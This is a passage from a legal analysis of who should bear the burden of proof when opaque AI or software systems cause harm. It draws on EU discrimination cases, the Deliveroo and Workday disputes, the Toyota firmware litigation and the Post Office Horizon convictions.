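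The proposal goes further than the US federal rule on lost data, because it covers information that nobody recorded and does not require bad intent. It therefore needs a different justification. A maker decides whether to install a recorder long before any accident, so a court can infer almost nothing from that decision about what a recording of a particular accident would have contained. The presumption makes more sense as an incentive for makers to install recorders.

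Courts will find it hard to decide what a log that never existed would have shown, and claimants will be tempted to say that it would have proved everything. A court could limit the presumption by considering what a proportionate log for that kind of machine normally contains.

One useful item is a snapshot, a saved copy of the model as it was at the time. Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, points out that an expert with a snapshot can change the inputs and observe the effect on the output. In the stroller case, the expert could replace the patterned banner with a plain one and run the scene again. If the robot then stopped, the pattern had made the difference, even if nobody could say how the model had processed it. A company that overwrites the old version in a routine update may therefore destroy valuable evidence, even if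 nobody can interpret the model.

Even a perfect log and a snapshot could not show why the model gave the stroller such a low score, so the presumption about logs does not apply if that is the remaining question. The Expert Group separately recommended helping victims when a technology makes proof unreasonably difficult, whether or not any evidence is missing.

### When both sides have everything

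Suppose the robot's maker kept complete logs and a snapshot, and handed over every parameter, training image and test result, but neither its engineers nor the family's expert can explain the low score. This is the most serious objection to the analogy with missing evidence. In nearly all the older cases, the defendant had the evidence, had destroyed it or could at least have collected it, whereas here the evidence has never existed in a usable form.

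Bathaee gives an example in which moving the burden achieves very little. A large investor lets an AI system choose its investments, and the system buys shares in a company that has lied about a research project. To sue for fraud, the investor must show that it relied on the lie. The investor can prove that some of the data it fed to the system depended on the project, but not that the system gave those data any weight. Making the company prove that the investor did not rely on the lie would give the company the same impossible task.

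In that example, the opaque system belongs to the claimant. A rule that opacity always counts against the defendant would reward the investor for using a system it could not explain. If opacity counts against anyone, it should probably count against whoever chose to use the system, whether claimant or defendant.

### What silence proves

An example with invented figures makes the objection more exact. Imagine that courts have asked 100 companies to each explain an accident, and that 30 of them sold a defective system. Suppose first that every company could explain its system if it wanted to. Companies with defective systems stay silent 80% of the time, and companies with sound systems stay silent 10% of the time, perhaps to save money or protect a trade secret. Then 31 companies are silent, 24 with defective systems and 7 with sound ones, so silence raises the probability of a defect from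 30% to about 77%.

Now suppose nobody can interpret any of the models. All 100 companies fail to explain the accident, and 30 of them have defective systems. The probability of a defect is still 30%, the same as before anyone asked for an explanation.

How strongly silence suggests a defect depends on how much more common it is among companies with defective systems than among the rest. If the probability of a defect starts at 30%, silence must be more than 7/3 (about 2.3) times as common among companies with defective systems to raise that probability above one half. In the first case it is eight times as common, which is more than enough. In the second, every company shares the same inability, so silence is equally common in both groups and the probability stays at 30%.

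A company that cannot explain its model can usually still produce documents about it, and the model's opacity does not excuse the company from doing so. Cofone notes that engineers can describe the data that went in, the error rates and the testing. If a company refuses to produce its test results, a court can draw an inference from that refusal.

The choice of model might also be evidence of whether the system is defective. Suppose that 90% of defective systems are unreadable, compared with 60% of sound ones. Learning that a system is unreadable would then raise the probability of a defect from 30% to about 39%. But complex models are often more accurate, and if 60% of defective systems and 90% of sound ones were unreadable, the probability would fall to about 22%. A court would need evidence about the particular kind of system before drawing either conclusion.

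So for intrinsic opacity, the case for shifting the burden has to rest on deterrence or fairness. The deterrence argument is that companies which expect to lose undecided cases will test more, monitor more closely and perhaps choose models they can explain, if the cost is reasonable.

The fairness argument is that somebody must bear the loss when nobody can find out what happened. It should be the deployer, which chose to use the robot and benefits from it, rather than the baby's family, which had no part in that choice. This is a respectable argument, but it applies equally to a deployer that took every reasonable precaution. Anyone it convinces may want strict liability, and it might be better to argue for that openly than to reach a similar result through the rules of proof.

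### Choosing a model that nobody can read

The most direct reply to the objection is that someone chose the uninterpretable model. Cofone and Strandburg stress that decision-makers control how technically opaque a system is, since they select the type of model. They add that a more explainable model performs worse by varying amounts, and that the loss may often be small. They also suspect that some designers deliberately choose opaque systems for jobs that transparent ones could do nearly as well, because opacity protects the designers from scrutiny.

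If that is what happened, the analogy with missing evidence regains much of its strength, because the company resembles a maker that left out the recorder. But the claimant would need to show that a readable alternative was available at the time and performed about as well. The defendant must also have made the choice itself, and a city that hires a cleaning contractor has probably never heard of the alternatives.

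The performance condition can easily fail. Suppose an unreadable vision model hits one obstacle per million metres of street and the best readable one hits three. A city that switched to the readable model would get better explanations but three times as many collisions. It would be perverse to presume a company at fault because it chose the safer model. For a system that predicts the length of a hospital stay from a patient's records, the gap might be much smaller, which would make choosing the unreadable model harder to defend. A court therefore has to compare the models before it can tell whether "You chose it" is a good reply.

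### Bathaee's sliding scale

Bathaee avoids an all-or-nothing answer by grading liability on two things: how transparent the system is, and how closely people supervise it.

| | Transparent system | Black box |
|---|---|---|
| More supervision | The ordinary tests of intent and causation apply | Using the system without understanding it counts as evidence of what the user intended and could foresee |
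| Less supervision | Looser tests, similar to those for an employer who supervises staff badly | The user or creator bears the risks that come from the opacity |

If a bank uses an opaque system to value homes and its staff check the results, the bank would be liable for relying on the valuations unreasonably, for example by ignoring an absurd figure or an obvious bias in the data. If a company lets an opaque system act on its own, a court would consider whether it was reasonable to release the system at all. In dangerous settings, such as medical procedures, Bathaee would hold the user or creator liable for harm regardless of fault. In safer settings, the claimant would still need to show negligence, but using a system that nobody understands might be enough to show it.

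Bathaee proposes shifting the burden of proof only for claims that require someone to give a basis for their conduct, as some securities, antitrust and constitutional claims do. If an opaque system acted autonomously, whoever relies on it would have to prove that its decisions were justified, and could point to the system's past accuracy.

This is compatible with the warning that shifting the burden merely moves the problem to the other side, because the defendant has to prove different things in the two cases. The fraudulent company would have to prove what went on inside somebody else's model, which is impossible. A company defending its own decisions can bring evidence about its testing, its monitoring and the system's record. Shifting the burden is therefore much easier to justify when the issue is the defendant's own conduct.

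Other parts of the scheme are less convincing. For autonomous black boxes, Bathaee would replace the test of whether the particular harm was foreseeable with something closer to whether harm of that sort was conceivable. Almost any accident is conceivable afterwards, so this test would exclude very little. Applying the scale also requires knowing how much supervision there really was. Clinical staff officially supervised nH Predict, but if their managers expected them to stay within 1% of its predictions, they may have had very little freedom to disagree with it. A court could find out only by looking at how the staff worked, which is why the employee performance records in that case matter.

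Bathaee opposes strict liability as a general rule, partly because a developer that cannot predict what its system will do cannot take precautions or buy the right amount of insurance. That seems too pessimistic, because an insurer can set a premium from the number of collisions per million metres without knowing how the vision model works.

### Human minds are opaque too

Courts do not presume that drivers were negligent just because nobody can read their neurons, so why should an unreadable model be treated differently? Bathaee answers that lawyers can cross-examine people and search their emails and memos, and courts can draw on long experience of how people usually behave, but none of these methods works on a deep neural network.

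The difference matters more in the areas that Bathaee mostly discusses, such as securities fraud, where a case can depend on what somebody believed. An ordinary negligence case depends mainly on what the driver did, and the driver's account of their own thoughts is only part of the evidence. In one respect a model can provide better evidence than a driver, because an expert with a snapshot of the model can repeat the same moment a thousand times with small changes.

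A more important difference is that when a robot causes the accident, there may be no careless employee at the scene. If a human cleaner had carelessly pushed a cart into the stroller, the family would have had to prove only the cleaner's carelessness, and the employer would normally have had to pay. With a robot, the family has to trace the accident back to someone's earlier mistake in design, testing or maintenance. That is harder to prove, even though the cleaner's brain was no easier to read than the robot's model. This supports giving the family some help, but because there is no employee to blame, not because the model is opaque.

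### Is "unexplainable" the right word?

Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a "Black Hole" for Human Agency*, argues that the debate starts from a misleading premise. In its documents, the European Commission describes AI systems as autonomous, opaque and unpredictable, and concludes that victims may find it impossible to link a harmful output to anything a person did. Kim objects that a machine-learning system only carries out mathematical operations that people have set up. An autonomous car that leaves the road has applied its parameters to its inputs, and those parameters came from a choice of model, training data and learning method. The calculation is extremely complex, but Kim does not think that makes it inexplicable. In Kim's view, human control has spread among many people, and it is hard to find out whose conduct mattered.

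Kim fears that courts which accept the usual view will fail to hold the responsible people liable. The fear is reasonable because a model's opacity can help defendants as well as claimants. If nobody could have understood the model, a company can argue that nobody could have foreseen the accident.

However, Kim's description does not give the family the evidence they lack. They may accept that every step was a calculation and still not know whether different training images would have made the robot stop. Kim also says that current systems produce the same output from the same input if all relevant conditions are the same. To reproduce an output after an accident, an expert needs the inputs, the settings and the right version of the model, so the argument makes good logs more important.

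A court should not presume that a model was defective because nobody can explain it, since the same is true of sound models. It could instead presume something about a particular human decision, such as that the supplier raised the detection threshold without testing the effect on pushchairs. The supplier would know whether it had run that test, and could prove it if it had.

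## Opaque decisions in discrimination law

In European discrimination law, opacity has helped to shift the burden of proof since 1989. The burden shifts to the employer that used the opaque system (in AI terms, the deployer), even if the employer has destroyed no evidence. But claimants have usually needed to show something besides opacity, such as the statistical gap between women and men in the leading case.

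### The pay supplements at Danfoss

That case is the European Court of Justice's Case 109/88 (1989), usually called *Danfoss* after the employer, a Danish manufacturer. Danfoss paid everyone in a grade the same basic wage, plus individual supplements for flexibility, vocational training and seniority. Employees saw only their total pay. According to ICLR's *Handels-og Kontorfunktionærernes Forbund i Danmark v Dansk Arbejdsgiverforening* (1991), a law report of the case, only the employer knew the criteria for the supplements.

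A union brought the complaint to a Danish arbitration board on behalf of two women. It produced pay figures for 157 workers, which showed that the men earned on average 6.85% more than the women. The board asked the European Court who had to prove what.

Normally, a worker who alleges discrimination has to prove it. These women could show a pay gap but not which criterion had produced it, so the normal rule would have left them with no effective way to enforce equal pay. The Odbor kompatibility s právem ES, a Czech government department, summarises the Court as holding that transparency is necessary to determine whether a wage system works without discrimination. The Court therefore required the employer to prove that its pay practice is not discriminatory if the pay system totally lacks transparency and a woman establishes that women earn less than men on average across a relatively large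 number of employees.

Opacity alone was not enough to shift the burden, because it affected the men at Danfoss just as much and so did not suggest that women were worse off. The statistics did suggest this, and because the pay system was opaque, the women did not have to trace the gap to a particular criterion. Strong statistics can occasionally shift the burden without any opacity. In *Specialarbejderforbundet i Danmark v Dansk Industri* (1995), the Court required an employer to justify an appreciable pay difference between two jobs of equal value if almost all the workers in one were women and most in the other were men.

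The Court also said that, to meet this burden, an employer would have to show how it had applied each criterion, which would force it to make its pay system transparent. If "flexibility" meant the quality of the work and women consistently scored lower, the employer must have misapplied the criterion, since the Court found it inconceivable that women's work was generally worse. If it meant willingness to work varying hours in different places, it could disadvantage women with family duties, and the employer had to show that it mattered for the tasks in question. Seniority needed no special justification. A later ruling, which Jurisprudence of the European Union's *Equal pay for men and women* describes as a refinement of *Danfoss*, makes an exception where an employee can substantiate that a seniority system is likely to discriminate.

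Danfoss chose to keep its pay system opaque and could have explained it. An employer that sets pay with an uninterpretable model cannot do the same, but it has other ways to meet the burden that don't require reading the model's parameters. It could show that the pay gap disappears when it compares women and men with the same training and length of service, or that the model's pay awards closely follow measured output.

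### Employers that refuse to explain

A rejected job applicant rarely has figures for the employer's whole workforce. Galina Meister, a Russian-born engineer in Germany, applied twice in 2006 for a software developer's job at Speech Design. The company rejected her both times without an interview and would not say whether it had hired anyone else. She suspected discrimination based on her sex, age and ethnic origin.

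In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that EU law gave a rejected job applicant no right to know whether the employer had hired someone else. But it held that a national court could count an employer's refusal to give any information among the facts that suggest discrimination. Other relevant facts were that her qualifications matched the advertisement and that the company had not interviewed her either time she applied. Germany's Federal Labour Court nevertheless dismissed her claim in 2013.

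Treating a refusal to disclose information as one sign of discrimination among several seems about right. Speech Design knew whom it had hired, so its silence was at least some evidence. A company that hands over its records but cannot explain a model's score has not refused to disclose anything, and *Meister* gives a court little reason to count the missing explanation against it.

The EU's Pay Transparency Directive (2023) goes further, though only for pay. Employers must tell workers which criteria determine their pay and, on request, what women and men doing the same work earn on average. Larger employers must also report their pay gap. An employer that has not met these duties must prove that it did not discriminate in pay, even if the worker has produced no facts suggesting that it did. This does not apply if the employer proves that its breach was manifestly unintentional and minor.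 Member states had until 7 June 2026 to put the directive into national law.

The directive thus removes the need for statistics when the employer has unlawfully failed to provide them. It may also apply to intrinsic opacity. An employer that lets an uninterpretable model set wages could find it hard to state the criteria for pay, and if a court considered that a breach, the burden of proof would shift to the employer even though it had hidden nothing.

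### Deliveroo's ranking of riders

A court in Bologna applied similar rules to an algorithm on 31 December 2020. The delivery company Deliveroo had ranked its riders by reliability and how often they worked at peak times. The best-ranked riders could book shifts for the following week from 11 a.m. on Monday, while others had to wait until 3 p.m. or 5 p.m., when fewer shifts remained. A rider who missed a booked shift, or cancelled less than 24 hours before it, could lose points whatever the reason.

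Three trade unions argued that this penalised riders who went on strike. Under Italian law, they had to present facts from which the court could presume discrimination, and Deliveroo then had to prove that there was none. The court did not require figures on how many strikers had lost work. Indirect discrimination includes rules that could put a protected group at a particular disadvantage, so it was enough that the ranking treated a striking rider like an unreliable one.

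Deliveroo did not prove how it calculated the scores, and the judge held this against it. The company made exceptions, for instance when a rider had had an accident or the app had failed, so the judge concluded that the company could take account of the reason for an absence when it wanted to. The court found indirect discrimination and ordered Deliveroo to pay the unions €50,000.

This case is closer than *Danfoss* to that of an AI deployer, but here too the opacity was a choice, since Deliveroo could have disclosed its formula. The unions also knew the one rule that mattered, that late cancellations counted regardless of the reason, and could build their case on it. If a neural network had learned to give strikers fewer shifts without anybody writing such a rule, the unions would probably have needed statistics.

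### Disparate impact in the United States

American law has a comparable doctrine for neutral-looking practices, called disparate impact. The main statute for employment is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act. A claim under it has up to three stages:

1. The claimant identifies a particular employment practice and shows that it causes a disparity by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.
2. The employer must demonstrate that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. This shifts the burden of persuasion as well as the burden of production.
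3. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

The statute accommodates opacity at the first stage by allowing a court to treat a whole decision-making process as one practice if the claimant demonstrates that its elements cannot be separated for analysis. As in *Danfoss*, the claimant need not identify which element caused the disparity but still has to prove that the disparity exists.

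We can calculate how often chance would produce a gap in selection rates without knowing how the model works. Suppose an employer uses a model to screen 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and it recommends 120 of the men and 80 of the women for interview. If the model treated both groups alike, chance would produce a gap that large only about three times in a thousand. If the employer had screened only 50 of each and the model had recommended six men and four women, the rates would be the same, but the gap could easily be due to chance.

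In *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, Kim and Eisler (2026) reject the common view that opaque models defeat discrimination law. They argue that the human mind was the original black box and that disparate impact developed to deal with decisions whose reasoning nobody could inspect. A model is easier to test than a mind, since an expert can rerun it on altered applications. It is also easier to identify as a single practice. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), a very large group of women failed to win class status partly because thousands of managers had used their own judgment in different ways.

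Kim and Eisler also argue that opacity hurts the employer at the second stage, because a company will struggle to justify a model it cannot interpret. That is less certain, since employers have long defended hiring tests by showing that high scorers later perform well in the job. They can do the same for a model without explaining any individual score. Opacity is a greater handicap for an employer that has never checked whether its model's scores predict performance.

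The more serious difficulty comes earlier, because applicants often do not know that a model screened them and see only their own rejection. Kim and Eisler think the doctrine is sound but that too little information is available to apply it. Their reforms would leave the burden of proof unchanged, but would let testers send in fictitious applications, require employers to report outcomes by group, and give regulators access to aggregate results.

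Federal agencies are unlikely to fill the gap at present. An April 2025 executive order directed them to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority (Chang 2026, *Algorithm as Agent*). In a June 2026 memorandum, the Justice Department questioned whether disparate-impact liability under Title VII is constitutional. Neither document changed the statute, so private claimants can still sue.

### Mobley v. Workday

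In the most important pending case, filed in February 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, which makes recruitment software, but did not sue any of the employers that used it. Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, had applied for more than 100 jobs through the software. He says every employer rejected him, often within minutes.

No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the intentional discrimination claims but allowed the disparate impact claims to continue. In May 2025, she provisionally approved a nationwide opt-in collective for the age claim. Workday had disclosed that its software processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. More than 15,000 people have joined the collective, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

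Workday also disputes whether job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination statute. Two federal appeal courts have held that they cannot, as HR Dive reports, but the California district court has disagreed. In July 2026 Judge Lin refused to let Workday appeal on this point before the case ends, as Mealey's reported in *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026). On 10 November, Workday asked her to break up the age collective and to refuse class status for the claims of race, sex, age and disability discrimination. She will hear both matters on 9 March 2027.

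#### Who answers for the vendor's tool

Title VII applies to employers and "any agent" of an employer. Judge Lin held that Workday could be an agent because, on Mobley's account, its software took part in the decision by recommending some applicants and rejecting others. The maker of a spreadsheet program would not be an agent merely because an employer used it to filter out everyone over forty.

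Chang would decide whether a vendor is an agent by how much weight its output carries in the hiring decision. A vendor whose software rejects people before a recruiter sees them is an agent, but one that supplies a list of candidates without scoring them is not. Tools that only make recommendations are harder to classify, and Chang would treat the vendor as an agent if recruiters almost never override them. Someone who only publishes a model for download would not be an agent, and an employer that runs the model would be liable for the results. Employers remain liable for their own hiring practices no matter who supplied the tool.

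California's rules are less favourable to vendors. In June 2026 Judge Lin let claims under the state's employment law proceed because Workday had allegedly designed and run its tools from its headquarters there. Workday argued that it could be liable only if its customers were. As Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* explains, she disagreed because, under a 2023 state precedent, an agent is directly liable for its own part in the regulated activity.

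Workday says the claims are false and that its tools do not make hiring decisions. It told Reuters that its technology "looks only at job qualifications" (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). That would be a stronger defense against a claim of intentional discrimination than against one of disparate impact, since a neutral qualification can still exclude one group more than another. The plaintiffs also allege that the software can use gaps in employment history as a sign of illness.

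If the case reaches the second stage, Workday and its customers may each have part of the information needed for the defence, because Workday knows how the software scores people and each employer knows what its jobs require.

#### The missing statistics

The plaintiffs' main problem so far has been getting evidence from Workday, which has little to do with unreadable parameters. They asked for the results of Workday's own bias tests and for its customers' applicant data, and on 29 May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused both requests. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that attorney-client privilege protected the tests because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday did not control the applicant data, which its customers own under its standard contract (CDF Labor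 Law, 2026).

The plaintiffs had also subpoenaed other organisations, some of which had replied that the plaintiffs should get the data from Workday. The magistrate judge encouraged the parties to work this out. She did order Workday to produce demographic reports about its own workforce, because it uses the same tools in its hiring.

Workday now relies on the missing data in its defence. It says the plaintiffs' expert could not analyse age because the data the plaintiffs obtained does not include it, and that there is no evidence the software scored most of the people who joined the collective. It also says the plaintiffs' sworn statements describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. Those outcomes are common in any job search, so the comparison proves little without rejection rates for each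 group. But the plaintiffs have to produce those rates, and so far have not been able to.

It is unclear whether the European rules would have helped the plaintiffs against Workday. *Danfoss* also requires statistics. *Meister* might have let a court take account of a refusal to provide any information, but Workday has provided some. American courts generally draw no adverse inference from a valid claim of privilege, so lawyers who supervise a company's bias tests can keep unfavourable results out of a case at little risk.

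### A presumption that the system malfunctioned

American legal scholars Janine Hiller and Destynie Sewell proposed in 2025 that courts address this problem with a rebuttable presumption of AI malfunction. A claimant would have to show that the defendant used an advanced AI system, that the system is opaque, and that it made consequential decisions about individuals. The court would then presume the system was biased or flawed, and the developer or vendor could rebut this. They want the duty to explain to fall on whoever is best able to do so. In discrimination cases, the presumption of malfunction would lead to a second presumption, that the system had a disparate impact.

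Hiller and Sewell apply both presumptions to a pending employment case. On facts like Mobley's, a claimant could meet the three conditions fairly easily. Software that ranks job applicants makes consequential decisions, and outsiders cannot see how it reaches them. The claimant would not need applicant data from hundreds of employers before the vendor had to respond. The vendor could rebut the presumption with outcome data showing no disparity, or by disclosing bias tests it had kept privileged. It could also contest the conditions themselves, for example by showing that its feature is a simple keyword match anyone can follow.

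The claimant would still have to connect the system to their own application, because a malfunction could not have affected someone the vendor's software never scored. The employer could also still defend the system as job-related, since a disparity is lawful under Title VII if the employer proves business necessity and the claimant cannot point to a better alternative.

The proposal's effect depends on which burden it shifts. A judge-made presumption in a federal case would normally follow Rule 301 and shift only the burden of production, which a vendor could meet with a competent expert report finding no disparity. Congress would probably have to legislate to shift the burden of persuasion.

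Hiller and Sewell rely on Supreme Court decisions that used presumptions to reflect common sense and probability, to be fair to the parties and to save courts effort. Probability is their weakest argument. If nearly all advanced systems are opaque, opacity does not help a court tell the biased ones from the rest, so the presumption would need evidence that most such systems are biased. The fairness argument is better, at least when the defendant has outcome data or could easily collect it. A narrower rule would presume a disparity only against a defendant that could produce results by group and did not. Even under that rule, the court in Mobley's case would have to consider whether Workday should have arranged access to its customers' data.

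### From many decisions to one accident

One objection to extending the approach in *Danfoss* to accidents is that it depends on having many similar decisions to compare. Even within discrimination law, claimants have to prove more when there is only one comparison. *Brunnhofer v Bank der Osterreichischen Postparkasse AG*, an account of a 2001 case by the trade union law firm Thompsons, describes a bank employee who received a smaller monthly supplement than one male colleague. The bank said that he was more able and had more responsibility. The European Court held that she had to prove that she earned less and that they did the same work or work of equal value before the bank had to justify the difference.

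The family in the stroller accident has a single collision. Even if they obtained figures for the whole fleet, those might not prove what caused it. Suppose the robots hit two obstacles per million metres before the supplier raised the detection threshold and three afterwards, with nothing else changed. About one in three of the later collisions would then be due to the new threshold. That is strong evidence that the new threshold causes collisions in general, but the chance that it caused this one is only about 33%, so a court that requires more than 50% would reject the claim. Fleet figures alone would be enough only if the collision rate had more than doubled.

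Statistics are no better at explaining individual rejections. In the example of the 2,000 applicants, the model rejected 920 women, 40 more than if women had done as well as men, so the disparity accounts for only about 4% of the women's rejections. Discrimination law still makes the employer justify the model, because an unjustified disparity is itself unlawful and the first stage does not require proof of why any particular woman was rejected. When courts later decide who gets compensation in group cases, they often make the employer prove that it would have rejected a particular applicant anyway.

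The objection is right about current accident claims, but statistics are only part of the reason. A discrimination claim can succeed without an explanation of the mechanism because the law treats a pattern of results as a wrong, whereas negligence and product liability require a link between a failing and one injury. Fleet figures could still help the family prove that the higher threshold was careless or made the robot defective, but they would need other evidence or a separate presumption of causation to link the threshold to the stroller accident.

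## Inferring a fault in software nobody could trace

Courts sometimes infer a fault from the circumstances of a single accident, without fleet statistics or an explanation of how the failure happened. Three disputes over complex software show how much depends on who has to prove what. American judges let juries consider whether Toyota's software had made cars speed up, although nobody could identify the bug responsible. English courts presumed that the Post Office's accounting system worked, and convicted hundreds of innocent people. In a Florida case against Tesla, the plaintiffs bore the ordinary burden of proof and nearly had to meet it without the car's record of the crash.

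Only Tesla's system used machine learning. Toyota's and the Post Office's were conventional programs that people had written and others could read once they had access. The three disputes are therefore better evidence about secrecy and missing records than about intrinsic opacity.

### The Toyota source code

In September 2007, a 2005 Toyota Camry sped up and hit a wall in Eufaula, Oklahoma. The crash seriously injured the driver, Jean Bookout, and killed her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Toyota argued that Bookout had pressed the accelerator instead of the brake. Beasley Allen, a law firm on the plaintiffs' side, says Toyota could not explain the 150-foot skid mark the car left before the impact. The mark suggests she was trying to stop, though a driver could also leave a skid mark by pulling the handbrake while pressing the accelerator by mistake.

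In this model, software decides how far to open the throttle, which controls the flow of air into the engine. The software runs as many small tasks that share one processor and its memory. Michael Barr, an expert for the plaintiffs, examined the source code and found several kinds of bug that could corrupt the memory.

One of Barr's findings concerned the stack, an area of memory that programs use for temporary data. If the stack overflows, it overwrites whatever is stored next to it. EDN's *Toyota's killer firmware* reports that Toyota claimed the software used only 41% of its stack, whereas Barr put the figure at about 94%. Toyota's analysis had missed about 350 functions, among other things. The software kept second copies of many important values to detect corruption, but not of the target throttle angle.

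Barr theorized that corrupted memory could stop a task that both controlled the throttle and monitored the accelerator pedal. Its failure could therefore leave the throttle open and disable a safeguard at the same time. Tests on a real car confirmed that the driver would lose control of the throttle if the task stopped. They also showed that if the driver was already braking at that moment, the engine would keep powering the car until the driver took their foot completely off the brake, which few people in a runaway car would think to do.

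The experts could show that the software was capable of causing such a crash and that Toyota's safeguards might not have prevented it. They could not prove that a particular bug had occurred in Bookout's car, because corrupted memory disappears when the engine is switched off and leaves no physical damage.

The plaintiffs could make even this argument only because they had access to the code. According to Cole Legal Group (2013), Toyota's source code was kept in a secured facility in Maryland, under a protective order that both sides had agreed to. Shortly before the trial, only two of Beasley Allen's lawyers could see it, and Toyota opposed giving more lawyers access. Yoshida (2013), in *Toyota Case*, describes the trial as the first, among several hundred such cases, in which a jury heard extensive expert testimony on the code.

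On 24 October 2013 the jury found Toyota liable and awarded $3 million in compensation. It also found that Toyota had acted in "reckless disregard" of others (Los Angeles Times, *Jury hits Toyota with $3-million verdict in sudden acceleration death case*, 2013). The parties settled before the jury could set punitive damages. Two weeks earlier, Toyota (2013) had announced a jury verdict in its favor in Los Angeles, where the family of Noriko Uno argued that a 2006 Camry was defective because it had no system to override the accelerator when the driver braked.

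#### Why a judge did not require a specific bug

Many of the federal claims went to Judge James Selna in California. One concerned Ida St. John, who was 83 when her Camry crashed. Her side could not identify the bug that had supposedly opened the throttle, and Toyota asked Selna to end the case without a trial.

In October 2013 he dismissed the claims for negligence and a manufacturing defect, meaning a fault in how Toyota built that one car. But he let the claims for defective design and failure to warn go to trial, because the evidence "would allow a reasonable jury to find in his favor", according to Insurance Journal's *Toyota Must Face Trial in Federal Sudden-Acceleration Case* (2013). The plaintiff did not have to name the exact bug if the circumstances of the crash and the experts' criticisms of the software could persuade a jury that a design defect had caused the crash.

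Plaintiffs who argue from circumstances must still tell the manufacturer in good time what allegations it has to answer. Earlier in the litigation, Selna had struck out a report by an expert who claimed to have found a specific bug, because it arrived four months after the deadline. OC Weekly quotes him as saying that the "umbrella term 'software defects'" could not be used to introduce an entirely new defect so late.

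### The malfunction doctrine

American courts have long allowed similar reasoning for products without software. Under the malfunction doctrine, a product's failure can itself be evidence that it was defective. The American Law Institute is a body of judges, lawyers and academics that publishes influential summaries of the law. Under its *Restatement* on product liability, a jury may infer that a product was defective when sold, even if nobody can identify the defect. The accident must be of a kind that ordinarily results from a product defect, and in the particular case it must not have been solely the result of something else. The doctrine resembles *res ipsa loquitur*, except that the jury infers a defect rather than carelessness.

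Florida's version, the Cassisi inference, comes from a 1981 case about a clothes dryer. *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On* (Rabb, 2026) describes its use in a recent case against Ford. A Mustang that another company had fitted with a supercharger exploded in 2017, and its owner, Robert Hetsler, lost both hands. The experts never determined the cause. The judge told the jury about the inference, and the jury awarded $103 million.

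A Florida appeal court upheld the award in July 2026, but mainly because it found Ford's arguments insufficient and misleading, so the decision does not strongly endorse the doctrine. The case also shows why manufacturers dislike the doctrine. Hetsler first said he had been asleep in the parked car with the engine running, and later said he had been driving. His conflicting accounts and another company's changes to the car made it harder to rule out causes for which Ford was not responsible.

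Ruling out other causes matters because a defect may be a rare explanation for a common kind of accident. Suppose drivers who press the wrong pedal cause 900 of every 1,000 sudden-acceleration crashes, and software causes the other 100. Without further evidence, driver error is the more likely cause of any one crash. Suppose also that 3% of the pedal mistakes and 60% of the software failures leave signs of hard braking. Software then caused 60 of the 87 crashes with such signs, or about 69%. On these invented figures, the braking evidence would decide the case even if nobody found the bug.

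The doctrine suits products that do something they should never do, such as accelerating while the driver brakes. It is harder to apply to a vision model, which will miss some objects even if its developer designed and tested it well. The family in the stroller accident could argue that a slow robot in good daylight should never hit a stationary stroller, but they would also have to address the possibility that vandals' stickers caused the collision. The EU's product liability rules contain a related presumption for obvious malfunctions.

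In the American version, the injured person still has the burden of persuasion, and a manufacturer with good evidence about its design can try to convince the jury that the driver was at fault. The doctrine is therefore less demanding for a defendant than a full reversal of the burden would be.

### The Post Office and the presumption that computers work

English criminal courts started from nearly the opposite assumption. Horizon was an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied and the government-owned Post Office used in its branches. Sub-postmasters, who ran most of the branches under contract, generally had to make up any shortfall. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office often treated it as theft, and it brought many of the prosecutions itself.

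Between 1984 and 1999, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act required a prosecutor who relied on a computer record to show that the computer had been working properly. *Computer says guilty* (Green, 2023) explains that this reversed an older presumption, under which a court assumes that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Law Commission recommended abolishing section 69, partly because it thought that most computer errors were either immediately obvious or caused by mistakes in data entry. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, which restored the older presumption, and it still applies.

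Accused sub-postmasters could in theory rebut the presumption by producing such evidence. But a bug that creates a false shortfall looks much like a theft from the counter, and Fujitsu and the Post Office held most of the information that could distinguish the two. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that the evidence needed to rebut the presumption is unlikely to be available without access to the system. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, asked the court for more of Horizon's data before her 2010 trial. She did not get what she needed and went to prison while pregnant.

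Mayer Brown (2025) reports that more than 900 sub-postmasters were convicted on evidence from Horizon between 1999 and 2015, although other accounts give this as the number prosecuted. In the previous 11 years there were 90 convictions, most of them after Horizon's introduction in 1996, so the rate rose from about 8 a year to about 56. This increase was a reason to suspect the new system, but each court saw only the case in front of it. In May 2024 Parliament took the unusual step of quashing the convictions by statute.

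#### The 2019 judgment

A group of 555 claimants sued the Post Office in the civil courts. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser held that Horizon had contained many bugs, which had repeatedly created false shortfalls in branch accounts. He found that the early version was "not remotely robust" and that Fujitsu's staff could alter branch accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge.

The evidence included thousands of Fujitsu's internal incident reports and a log of known errors, which the Post Office had resisted disclosing. Once the experts could read these records, they could trace particular bugs to particular branches. In 2015, a sub-postmistress in Dalmellington, Scotland, recorded a transfer of £8,000 while her screen appeared to be stuck. Horizon entered it four times, which left her accounts wrong by £24,000. An engineer with the records could understand the bug, though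 it was hard to see from behind the counter.

#### How much the presumption was to blame

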